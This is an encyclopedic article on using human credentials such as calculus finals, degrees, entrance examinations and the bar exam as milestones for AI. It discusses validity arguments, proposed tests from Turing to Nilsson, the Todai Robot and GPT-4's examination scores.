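# Human credentials as milestones for AI: examinations, degrees, research papers and prizes

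## What a credential certifies in a person, and in a machine

A credential is a public certificate of ability that an institution grants to a person, such as a degree, a medical licence, a scholarly journal publication or a prize. People have long proposed credentials as milestones for artificial intelligence (AI), achievements named in advance as signs of progress. The proposals usually run from easier to harder, starting with a university entrance examination, then a degree, and later published research, a doctorate and a great prize.

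Credentials save a great deal of checking of what a person knows. A hospital that hires a surgeon does not examine her again in anatomy. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe licensing and certification as oversight of occupations by a federal government, a state or the profession itself. Examiners try to establish that a candidate has the knowledge and skills the work requires.

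AI researchers came to want outside yardsticks because the early field had made many ambitious promises and come nowhere near keeping them (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. DARPA, the American defence agency that paid for much of the research, had to judge whether anyone had made progress, and in the late 1980s it turned to narrow problems with public data and a hidden test set. The modern benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, grew out of that practice.

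A human examination has some advantages over a benchmark that AI researchers write themselves. Outsiders wrote its questions without machines in mind, and the syllabus and pass mark are usually public. Thousands of people have often sat it already, so a machine's mark can be compared with theirs. Benchmark builders have therefore borrowed from examinations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and found that 38.2% drew on human examinations or other existing material, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

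### From a mark to a decision

Whether a human credential works as a milestone for AI depends on validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test score. Validity is a property of that conclusion rather than of the test, and the review *Assessing professional competence in optometry* points out that the same test may be valid for some purposes and contexts but not for others.

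Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, turned this idea into a method. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he treats every interpretation of a score as an argument with the score as its premise, and tells validators to look for the assumptions most likely to be false. His example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide who may start calculus and who must first take a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus students need algebra, that the test measures the algebra they need, that the cutoff is set at the right score and, usually without noticing, that the remedial course works.

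Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, set out the later form of Kane's argument, which has four steps:

1. Scoring takes the examiner from a performance to a mark.
2. Generalisation takes the examiner from that mark to how the candidate would do on the whole range of similar questions.
3. Extrapolation goes from doing well on the test to doing well at the untested work that the test stands for.
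4. Decision goes from all of this to an action, such as admitting, licensing or hiring the candidate.

A failure at any step is enough to sink the conclusion, however good the evidence for the other three.

### One calculus examination, two candidates

Imagine a first-year calculus final with ten written problems, three hours, no notes and no calculator. A student gets 78 out of 100.

Scoring is the least troublesome part, though markers sometimes misread handwriting and rubrics sometimes omit unusual correct methods. Machine grading does not yet remove the problem. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 mark students' work with the same rubric as the teaching assistants. GPT-5's marks agreed moderately with the assistants' marks, well enough for informal feedback but not for a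 grade that counts. Keeping only the high-confidence marks raised accuracy to the human level but left roughly 70% of the items for people to grade.

Generalisation can fail because ten problems are a small sample. The student may have revised only those topics the night before. If each problem were marked right or wrong, and a candidate could solve 80% of all such problems, the standard error on a ten-problem paper would be about 13 percentage points. Teachers who report "78 in calculus" without the date, the room or the marker's name assume that none of these affected the score, as Kane notes of scores in general.

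The next step is to extrapolate from the calculus final to skills it did not test. Next term the student takes mechanics, where nobody tells her that a problem calls for an integral. She will probably cope, because people learn calculus by spending months on problem sets, and along the way they pick up habits that no examiner marks, such as noticing when an answer is absurd or asking for help. This inference fails for a student who learned recipes by rote. To decide whether to admit her to an engineering degree, the university also has to weigh the harm of admitting someone who will fail against the harm of turning away someone who would have managed.

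Now give the same paper to a language model, and suppose that it also gets 78.

Scoring a machine introduces new errors. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a special format, so a model that can do the mathematics can still lose marks for formatting. Scoring can also be too generous. Exact matching, the most common scoring rule, compares the answer with a key. A scorer who checks only the final answer will give full marks to a correct result even when the working is nonsense.

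A test measures a model's average error on *n* questions, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where *f* is the model, *xᵢ* is a question, *yᵢ* is its correct answer and ℓ is the rule that counts errors. The examiner wants to generalise from this to the average error over all possible questions of that kind, E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for treating the test average as an estimate of the wider one: the questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them.

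Human examinations do not easily meet the condition about the population, because examiners pick questions to suit people. In a contest that bans calculators, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, they choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and Bean and colleagues warn that a model's score on such problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers. Examiners also have no reason to ask the same question in several wordings, although small changes of wording are known to affect language models. *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model scored 62.9% on one real Calculus I examination, where the class averaged 88.8%, and 94.2% on the next, more than 12 points above the class. Gemma is far from the strongest model, and two examinations prove little, but a change of about thirty points within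 one course would be surprising in a student.

Students and machines differ most in what examiners can extrapolate from their marks. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", which means either examined by now and found green, or not examined by now and blue. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they imply different colours for the next emerald. Similarly, a score of 78 marks fits both "can do calculus" and "can do calculus when someone else has already posed the problem neatly". Teachers know from long experience which description holds up for students, but they have no such experience with a new kind of candidate. Cook and Hatala hold that validity evidence applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners from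 which it came.

Vendors of legal research tools have already wrongly inferred how well their products would perform at work. They advertised the tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation, which Reynolds cites, found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors relied on the tools' design rather than an examination mark, but the gap between evidence and performance at work is of the same kind.

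Suppose the model does extrapolate well, and an engineering firm must decide whether to let it check load calculations. The firm will use a product built on the model rather than the bare model that took the exam, probably with an engineer reviewing the output, and it cares whether a bad beam gets into a building. Reynolds argues that separate sound studies of the model, the product, the review and the outcome need not add up to a sound argument, since the conclusion of one may not be the premise the next one needs. A flaw in a widely used model also spreads further than one weak graduate's mistakes, because it recurs wherever people have installed the model.

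### The same pass, read twice

This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference at the extrapolation step. Each "machine" is a different system.

| Invented example | Can do the job | Cannot do the job |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 people who passed | 90 | 10 |
| 100 machines that passed | 54 | 46 |

Suppose 200 people sit an examination and half of them can do the job. Of the 100 capable people, 90 pass, but only 10 of the others do, because people mostly acquire exam skill and job skill together. Now suppose 120 machines sit the same examination and half of them can do the job. Capable machines pass at the same rate as capable people, so 54 of the 60 pass. But 46 of the 60 incapable machines also pass, because a machine can acquire exam skill alone. An employer who reads a machine's certificate like a person's would expect 90 of the 100 machines that passed to be able to do the job,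 but only 54 can.

The true figure might be 20 rather than 54, or 95 where the job closely resembles the examination. The only way to find out is to have machines that passed the examination do the job.

### Contamination, saturation and autonomy

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a system's training data, can increase the number of systems that pass a test without the ability it is meant to certify. A language model may have been trained on all of an exam's past papers, with solutions, whereas a student may work through a few years of them. Bean and colleagues note that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, and that memory of a closely related problem can be as damaging as memory of the problem itself. They point out that models did markedly worse when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a set of school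 arithmetic word problems.

A lower score on fresh questions suggests that the old score was inflated, but doesn't prove it. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a test of image recognition, systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. But the drop was smaller for the more accurate recent systems, so the researchers attributed it to slight differences in the pictures rather than overuse of the old test, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a price index of AI services, reports a similarly ambiguous result from an audit based on Kane's approach. Six of the nine benchmarks that the audit could check behaved differently for models from different years, even after an adjustment for scores near the ceiling. Contamination would explain this, but so might other differences between older and newer models.

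Another problem is saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits once used to test new methods, current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the test as solved. In the invented example, if all 120 machines passed, half of them could do the job, which is what an employer would have guessed without the examination.

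Autonomy is the share of the work, including choosing the problem and selecting the results, that a system does without human help. An invigilator guarantees that a student works alone, but when a machine takes the exam, someone has to report who typed in the questions, whether the model had a calculator, how many attempts it made and who picked the best one. Who picked the best attempt can matter a lot. Bean and colleagues mention an experiment with repeated trials in which the highest scores came from answers that the model was unlikely to give. On any single try the model probably would not produce such an answer, so a person who recognises the good attempt among the bad ones has done part of the work. Doctoral work requires more autonomy than a calculus exam because the student also has to find the problem.

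### The case against human tests, and the reply

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made the general objection in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, they argued that broad claims about AI routinely go beyond the particular tasks that benchmarks test. On their view, a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. Solving first-year calculus problems might qualify as one, but being intelligent does not.

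In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that tests such as the SAT and the bar examination do not distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one with flexible ability. She adds that a machine may not be able to do what a person with a similar score could do. Fresh, unpublished questions largely address the first objection but not the second, because a machine could pass a calculus exam it had never seen and still lack abilities that the same score would indicate in a person. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise think that researchers should not simply give human tests to language models, partly because nobody knows how closely the models' workings resemble human thought.

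Kane's placement example provides the best reply. If calculus requires algebra and the test measures that algebra, a low score is a reason to expect trouble. To call a high scorer "ready", the college must also assume that students above the cutoff know enough to succeed. A pass therefore removes one reason for doubt but leaves others. That is useful for machines, because if a model solves fresh calculus problems unaided, anyone who said it could not was wrong, and a sceptic must now name something else it lacks. Whether people then quietly change the standard, a habit known as the AI effect, is a separate question. Failure is less informative for a machine than for a student, since the answer format alone may have caused it.

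Scores can also rank machines even when they don't measure how good any one machine is. The systems that did best on ImageNet tended to do best on other image tests, even where every system's absolute score fell sharply. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a similar result for an index that combines many benchmarks. The index rises with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.880) and tracks two external criteria, so the audit passed the index on extrapolation. The agreement with external criteria is stronger evidence than the correlation with release date, which is easier to achieve because developers work to raise these scores.

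A stricter check needs several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two old requirements from psychology: tests of the same ability should agree, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others. A single calculus pass cannot meet either requirement, which is a good reason to look at credentials in a series.

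## The sequences of milestones that have been proposed

Most proposals for measuring machines by human achievements began as attempts to improve on the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a judge converse with a person and a machine without seeing either. If the judge could not tell which was which, people should accept that the machine was intelligent. Researchers later wanted tests that showed more about what a machine could do, and several proposed tests based on the stages of a human education or career.

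### Passing for an expert

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, spent much of his career on expert systems, programs that match specialists in one narrow field. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) complained that the judge in Turing's test has to combine assessments of many kinds of ability into a single verdict. A machine that devised physical theories as well as Einstein but handled ordinary language badly would fail. He therefore proposed testing the depth of a machine's reasoning rather than its breadth.

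In the Feigenbaum test, the organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a judge poses problems to a computer and a human expert, and asks them for explanations and theories, without knowing which is which. The judge and the expert both work in that field and belong to the US National Academies, the country's elite scientific bodies. The players may keep to the field's jargon, so everyday English matters less. The computer passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields cannot reliably identify it.

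How hard that is depends on the number of rounds, which Feigenbaum leaves open. Suppose, for example, that each judge can identify the machine 70% of the time. Over ten rounds, a judge must be right at least nine times to show that she is doing better than guessing, by the usual 5% standard in statistics. A 70% judge does that only about 15% of the time, so at least one of the three will almost certainly fall short and the machine will pass. Over 100 rounds, a judge needs only 59 correct answers, which she nearly always gets, and the same machine passes about 2% of the time.

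The test also has an upper limit. Feigenbaum noticed that a machine far beyond human ability would be easy to tell from a person, because it would offer theories no human had reached. He guessed that, if researchers tackled the problem seriously, his journal's hundredth anniversary issue (about 2053) could publish results from such a machine. Hiroaki Kitano's later Nobel Turing Challenge aims for discoveries of this kind that are worthy of a Nobel Prize.

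Feigenbaum's sequence of credentials appears in a second challenge, about how a machine could acquire an expert's knowledge, which he thought mattered more than powerful reasoning. In his plan, people first encode an elementary textbook by hand. The program then reads the next text in the field, and the next, while people supply no more than 10% of the changes to its knowledge. He considered human-level performance at the end of a college major, then a master's degree, then a PhD to be significant progress towards passing the expert test. He did not say who would examine the program at these stages.

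### Doing the job

Nils Nilsson, also at Stanford, proposed in 2005 to drop imitation and use an "employment test" instead. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage, which says that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The test measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, showed the same sample of 22 occupations, taken from an American list of more than 1,500. The sample includes paralegal, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. At least eight of the 22 are manual jobs, such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, so a program without a body could never get a full score. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and he replied by asking what else they thought "human-level" meant,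 given that humans do all of those jobs.

The employment test needs no extrapolation because it tests machines on the work itself. But someone still has to decide what performance is acceptable. Nilsson didn't say who, and in practice it would be employers and customers. The fraction also depends on how jobs are weighted. If each job title counts equally, automating geographers raises the fraction as much as automating retail salespeople, who are far more numerous.

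Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, argues that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it. Washing machines, for example, changed how laundry is done without passing any test of scrubbing clothes by hand. On this view, a machine could change an industry while scoring poorly on the industry's old job descriptions, and Nilsson's fraction would not reflect the change.

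Others object to the goal more than to the measurement. Nilsson (2010) reports that the AI researchers Pat Hayes and Ken Ford rejected human-level AI as an aim because programs already outdid people in many areas and the world has no shortage of human minds. Nilsson answered that employers would always want something cheaper than people, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) worries about employers' incentive to replace people. He warns of a "Turing Trap", in which machines that replace workers, rather than augment them, concentrate wealth and leave everyone else without the power to improve their position. That is a good reason to be careful about what one builds, but it doesn't make the fraction of automated jobs a worse measure of what machines can do.

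Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also proposed a test based on real-world results, which was whether an AI can make $1 million. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argued that language models had nearly passed Turing's test, or arguably already had, and that this revealed little about what AI could achieve or how it would affect society. An advantage of his test is that customers don't care whether their purchases count towards a benchmark. However, profit also depends on luck and on human help, such as opening a bank account. More recently, Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" on the grounds that the old test cannot reliably detect general intelligence.

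### Going to school

Turing suggested another route in 1950: build a program like a child's mind and educate it. Nilsson connects this with Marvin Minsky's 1961 remark that a learning system needs "a reasonably graded sequence of problems of growing difficulty". The machine must be able to solve the first problem using what it starts with, and each later problem by combining methods it developed earlier.

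Minsky's sequence is a curriculum, ordered so that the easy problems supply the parts for the hard ones. Schools teach algebra before calculus for the same reason. A language model, however, may train on school textbooks and research papers together, with nobody ensuring that it masters the textbooks first. In that case, an order that makes sense for teaching needs separate evidence before anyone uses it to measure progress.

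The most detailed plan for schooling machines came from a workshop at the University of Tennessee in 2009. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed seven scenarios as milestones towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad range of abilities people have. They took their goal, automating most paid work, from Nilsson. They mapped the scenarios on two axes, one for the stages of a child's own reasoning and one for what the child learns through other people and their tools. They set no fixed route between the milestones, so research teams could take them in different orders.

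In the preschool scenario, a robot or simulated agent plays with blocks and balls, acts out roles and talks with people. Testers give it variants of the tasks that psychologists use to measure young children's intelligence. In the reading scenario, the machine works through the ordinary primary-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the children. Books for early readers tell much of the story in pictures, so the machine has to recognise the characters and what they are doing. Later it must also evaluate texts critically, for example by spotting misinformation or judging the author's purpose.

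In the school scenario, the machine joins a real high-school class. It appears to the students as an avatar on a big screen, in a virtual copy of their classroom. It gets the textbooks in electronic form and doesn't have to see or hear, because monitoring equipment turns what happens in the room into symbols. If the equipment isn't good enough, staff do this instead, without the students' knowledge. Evaluators look at the machine's academic progress, how it solves problems, what its classmates think of it, and possibly whether the classmates learn more or less with it there. Using staff makes the scenario practical but takes away some of the machine's autonomy, since deciding which events in a noisy classroom matter is part of a student's work.

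Adams and colleagues also included a robot test named after Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who had doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. They thought most ten-year-olds could do it after a week of practice in different homes.

### Why enrol?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-wrote the roadmap with eleven others, proposed the robot college student test in New Scientist in 2012. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, the machine must enrol as a student, pass "the same classes that humans would" and earn the degree. A set of final papers would have been far easier to arrange. The roadmap, from the same year, is the best guide to why someone with Goertzel's views would require a whole degree instead.

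The paper warns of what it calls the "big switch statement". Researchers given a long list of tasks can write a separate narrow program for each, plus a simple rule for choosing between them. The result passes everything on the list and nothing else. Narrow programs had already done well on single examinations. Feigenbaum recalls that an early program for proving theorems in plane geometry did better on a standardised test than any of the thousands of high-school students who took it, though it would not have qualified for university.

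To discourage such solutions, Adams and colleagues recommended a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in a setting that the developers cannot know in advance, such as an arbitrary textbook. They also required that a system take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, would have failed this requirement, because its engineers had to rework it substantially for each new field. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person who changes jobs.

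A degree fits these recommendations well. Over several years a student takes dozens of courses with different lecturers, and has to learn each subject from whatever teaching is offered. A developer would find it much harder to prepare a program for all of this than for one known examination. Enrolment would therefore provide evidence of the ability to learn, and not only of what the candidate knows on the day of a final examination.

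But universities don't check that a student starts out ignorant. Suppose two machines take the same pharmacology course. One scores 85 on a test in the first week and 86 in the last, while the other goes from 20 to 80. Both pass, and the first gets the better grade, but only the second has shown that it can learn pharmacology from a course. Language models have made this a practical problem. In July 2022 Wikipedia listed Goertzel's condition on its own, but a later version adds that such models can pass degree-level examinations without attending the classes. If a model has already absorbed the syllabus, having it attend the lectures adds little. A fair version of the test would need courses on material new to the machine, or at least a test at the start of each course.

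It would also need a rule about help. Axios' *This robot went to college* reported that before the robot Bina48 took a single 16-week university course on the philosophy of love, the lecturer worked with its developers to prepare it.

### School grades without a school

Since 2023, AI companies and forecasters have often loosely compared models to people at the same stages, without enrolling the models or agreeing on an examination. In his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and he extrapolated the trend to an automated AI researcher in about 2027 or 2028. The same month Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said GPT-3 was at the level of a toddler. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive,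 Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic.

Within about fourteen months, the three speakers compared GPT-3 to a toddler, an elementary-school pupil and a high-school student, although the model had come out in 2020. They agreed that each model was better than the last, which is true and useful to know, but they had no common rule for converting ability into a school grade. The comparison also implies abilities that nobody has tested. A high-school student remembers last week's lesson, for instance, but GPT-4 at its launch retained nothing between conversations. Aschenbrenner's last stage is easier to check than the others because it names a job, and one can ask whether a machine does it.

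### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Single test or sequence | Must the machine learn? | Body needed? | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum test | Single test in three fields | No | No | Academy members |
| Feigenbaum's reading machine | Sequence up to a PhD and beyond | Yes, from texts | No | Academy members at the end; nobody named before that |
| Employment test | Single scale, the fraction of jobs done | Only where a job demands it | For many jobs | In practice, employers and customers |
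| 2012 roadmap | Several milestones with no fixed route | Yes | For coffee-making; optional in preschool | Varies: school assessments, psychological measures, classmates |
| Robot college student | Single degree made up of many courses | Intended, but a pass may not show it | Called a robot, but the condition says "machine" | The university |
| Suleyman's $1 million | Single test | No | No | The market |
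| School-to-researcher comparison | Sequence | No | No | Whoever makes the comparison |

The sequences in the table broadly follow the order of human development, but even before language models some researchers doubted that machines would develop in that order. Nilsson's 2008 lecture ends with a graph, bearing the name of the AI researcher Peter Hart, that plots AI's progress by human age. It starts with a 40-year-old diagnostician in about 1970, drops to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and reaches a ten-year-old at a date shown only as question marks. Nilsson also quotes a similar list by the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Nilsson thought that machines might well need these abilities first, and that people could then educate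 them like children.

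## Entrance and licensing examinations

Machines began passing written examinations more than sixty years ago. One of the earliest was SAINT (symbolic automatic integrator), an integration program that Slagle wrote at MIT for a doctorate under Marvin Minsky. *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961) describes the program.

### SAINT and the calculus final

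First-year students learn no fixed recipe for integration. They try a substitution, and sometimes it leads nowhere. SAINT dealt with this by searching:

1. It compared the integral with a short table of standard forms, such as ∫ cos *x* d*x* = sin *x*, and stopped if one matched.
2. If none matched, it made every change that could only help, such as moving a constant outside the integral or splitting a sum into separate integrals.
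3. If it was still stuck, it tried changes that might or might not help, such as a substitution. Each one produced a new integral. SAINT estimated how hard each new integral was, largely from how deeply its functions were nested, and went back to step 1 with the easiest.

The substitution *x* = sin *y* turns the integral of *x*⁴/(1 − *x*²)^(5/2) into ∫ tan⁴ *y* d*y*. One further substitution gives 32 ∫ *z*⁴/((1 + *z*²)(1 − *z*²)⁴) d*z*, which looks harder than the original. Another, *z* = tan *y*, gives ∫ *z*⁴/(1 + *z*²) d*z*. Dividing out the integrand leaves *z*² − 1 + 1/(1 + *z*²), and each of those terms is easy to integrate. A program that always tried the first idea on its list could waste hours on the harder integral. SAINT set it aside and came back to it only if the other substitution failed.

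Slagle gave SAINT 54 integrals from MIT's freshman calculus finals, and it solved 52 of them in an average of about two minutes. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) says that SAINT got an A on an MIT exam.

Nobody concluded that SAINT was as able as an MIT freshman, because anyone could look inside it. Minsky recalls that the finished program needed only about a hundred "facts". Most were simple rules of algebra, and some were for guessing which of two problems would be easier. Nothing in it dealt with limits, rates of change or reading an examination paper. Nobody can list the "facts" in a modern language model and see what is missing, so inspection can no longer settle how far an examination result extrapolates to other abilities.

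Minsky was more struck that his colleagues took until around 1970 to develop robot programs that could see and move well enough to stack children's blocks. He concluded that much expert thinking is simpler than a child's play, although the expert's rules may be very hard to discover. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories in 2011, he added that the subjects people find easier require more knowledge of the world.

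Reading the question was one of those harder tasks. Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT (1965) solved algebra problems stated in English, using a couple of hundred tricks about words. One trick was to assume that "is" usually means "equals". Given a puzzle about the age of "Bill's father's uncle", the program did not work out who that was, and only detected that the phrase resembled "Bill's father". Minsky thought it pointless to argue over whether this counted as understanding, but whether such tricks are enough matters a good deal for an examination candidate.

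### The Todai Robot

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics set out to build a program that could win a place at the University of Tokyo (Todai). The mathematician Noriko Arai led the project. Arai and Matsuzaki (2014), in *The impact of A.I. on education*, explain that they wanted to find out which intellectual skills still gave people an advantage over machines, so that schools could teach those skills.

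More than half a million Japanese school leavers sit the national multiple-choice test each year, and Todai admits about the top 0.5%. Applicants need roughly 80% across seven subjects to reach the second stage, a written examination in four subjects set by the university. According to Fujitsu, whose laboratory worked on the mathematics, the project aimed to score high marks on the national test by fiscal 2016 and reach the Todai threshold by fiscal 2021.

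The Todai Robot was a collection of programs, with different teams working on different subjects. The mathematics solver translated each problem from Japanese into formal logic, then rewrote it in a restricted language about real numbers that a mechanical procedure could solve. For example, "For which values of *a* does *x*² + *ax* + 1 = 0 have a real solution?" becomes a statement that some *x* satisfies the equation. The procedure eliminates *x* and leaves the answer, *a*² ≥ 4. Word-for-word translation tended to produce formulas too long for the procedure, so the researchers had to invent better algorithms. Arai and Matsuzaki estimate that they could solve about half of the entrance problems that the restricted language could express.

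World history questions required a completely different method. More than 75% of the social studies questions asked whether a statement was true, and the statement rarely appeared word for word in a textbook. For example, someone who reads in a textbook that Yasunari Kawabata won the Nobel Prize in Literature for his novel *Snow Country* knows that he wrote the book. A search engine cannot distinguish this from a statement that he criticised the book, because the same names appear in both. On a set of such questions, the best system in an international competition got 57% right.

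The history team made up some of the difference by hand. Arai told the Government of Japan (2016) that the team had fed the program several thousand examples of common sense, such as that people cannot cause events after they die. According to the National Institute of Informatics (2015), the history solver then scored 76, 30 points above the average.

The project measured its progress with commercial mock examinations that thousands of students also took. Japanese schools convert marks on such examinations to a standard score, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

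| Mock national test | Todai Robot | Average candidate | Standard score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 | 387 of 900 | 459.5 | 45.0 |
| 2015 | 511 of 950 | 416.4 | Over 57 |
| 2016 | 525 | 454.8 | 57.1 |

In 2013 the Todai Robot did worse than the average student, even though people had marked up the structure of the questions for its programs beforehand. The test company still judged it good enough for 404 of Japan's 744 private universities. After the 2015 test, the researchers gave it an 80% chance of admission at 474 universities, SoraNews24 (2015) reported. "Passing a university entrance examination" is therefore a very loose milestone, which the robot reached in 2013 or never, depending on the university.

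The 2015 score of 511 out of 950 is 54%, well below the 80% that Todai applicants need, although Engadget's headline was *AI has a better shot at Tokyo University than your kid*. If the marks follow a bell curve, a standard score of 57 is higher than those of about three-quarters of candidates, and the top 0.5% begins at about 76. The overall standard score hardly changed between 2015 and 2016, the year of the last results in the table (National Institute of Informatics, 2016).

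Mathematics was the exception. In 2016 the solver took a mock version of Todai's written paper for science applicants, completely solved four of the six problems and reached a standard score of 76.2, up from 44.3 a year earlier. Students who later won science places at Todai had averaged 59.4 on a comparable paper in 2013. Nagoya University (2016), which handled the language side of the solver, says that the team had also automated part of the processing that people used to do.

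The weak subjects were Japanese, English and physics. The mistakes in 2013 were on problems that required deep reading, common sense or an understanding of a situation, and three years of work did not solve this difficulty. In November 2016 the team gave up on admission to Todai. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require a broad grasp of meaning.

### What Arai concluded about pupils

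Arai was more worried about the students the robot had beaten. At the TED conference in 2017, she asked how an "unintelligent machine" that could not read had outperformed thousands of high-school children, according to Study International's *If robots can read and write better than us*. She answered that many pupils, much like the robot, absorbed facts without understanding them. She had also tested pupils' reading, and Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* reports that a third of middle-school pupils missed a simple comprehension question.

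Her conclusion depends on that second test. The robot's marks show that a candidate can get through much of the national examination without reading in any ordinary sense, but they don't show that the pupils did so, since a student and a program can reach the same answer in different ways. The reading test measures pupils' reading directly, and its results would have been just as worrying if nobody had built a robot.

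Her conclusion about machines has held up less well. In 2013 the robot scored 52 out of 200 in English, while students averaged 88.3. Ten years later, the language model GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile of human candidates on a test of verbal reasoning. It had been trained on huge amounts of text, without anyone having to program its common sense rule by rule.

### GPT-4's table of results

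GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did not need a separate solver for each subject. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists its scores on 34 tests, from the American bar examination to sommelier theory papers. OpenAI took the tests from public sources and said it had not trained the model specifically for them. If some of a test's questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI scored the test with and without them and reported the lower score. Some of the results follow, with the percentile among human candidates in brackets.

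| Examination | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform Bar Examination | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 154 of 170 (63rd) | 169 of 170 (99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school course) | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
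| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 46% | 77% |

The range of subjects was new, and GPT-4 improved greatly on its predecessor, GPT-3.5. But it scored at the 99th percentile in verbal reasoning and in the bottom quarter in English literature, which a human student would not normally do. Its AMC 10 score of 30 was even stranger, because random guessing earns the same on average. The contest has 25 questions with five options each, and gives 6 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a question left unanswered, so a blank paper would have earned 37.5.

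Some certificates also cover much more than the part GPT-4 took. Sommeliers, for example, must taste and serve wine, but GPT-4 took only the theory exam. OpenAI cautioned that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations.

Readers had to take the precaution against contamination on trust. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an analysis of language models in legal practice, objects that OpenAI disclosed neither how it trained the model nor how it assembled the training data. Outsiders therefore could not check which questions, or close variants of them, were in that data.

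OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, so its low marks don't show what current models can do. Written exams like those on which it scored high are now saturated, meaning they are too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

### The bar examination percentile

The best-known figure in the table was the 90th percentile on the bar examination, which American law graduates must pass to practise in most states. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical written tasks. Most states that use the Uniform Bar Examination set the pass mark at 270 out of 400. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the written half.

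The examiners don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not say where it got its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the likely source to unofficial charts based on Illinois results. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the examination in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were retaking it and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score of 298 with the scores of other groups.

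| GPT-4 compared with | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

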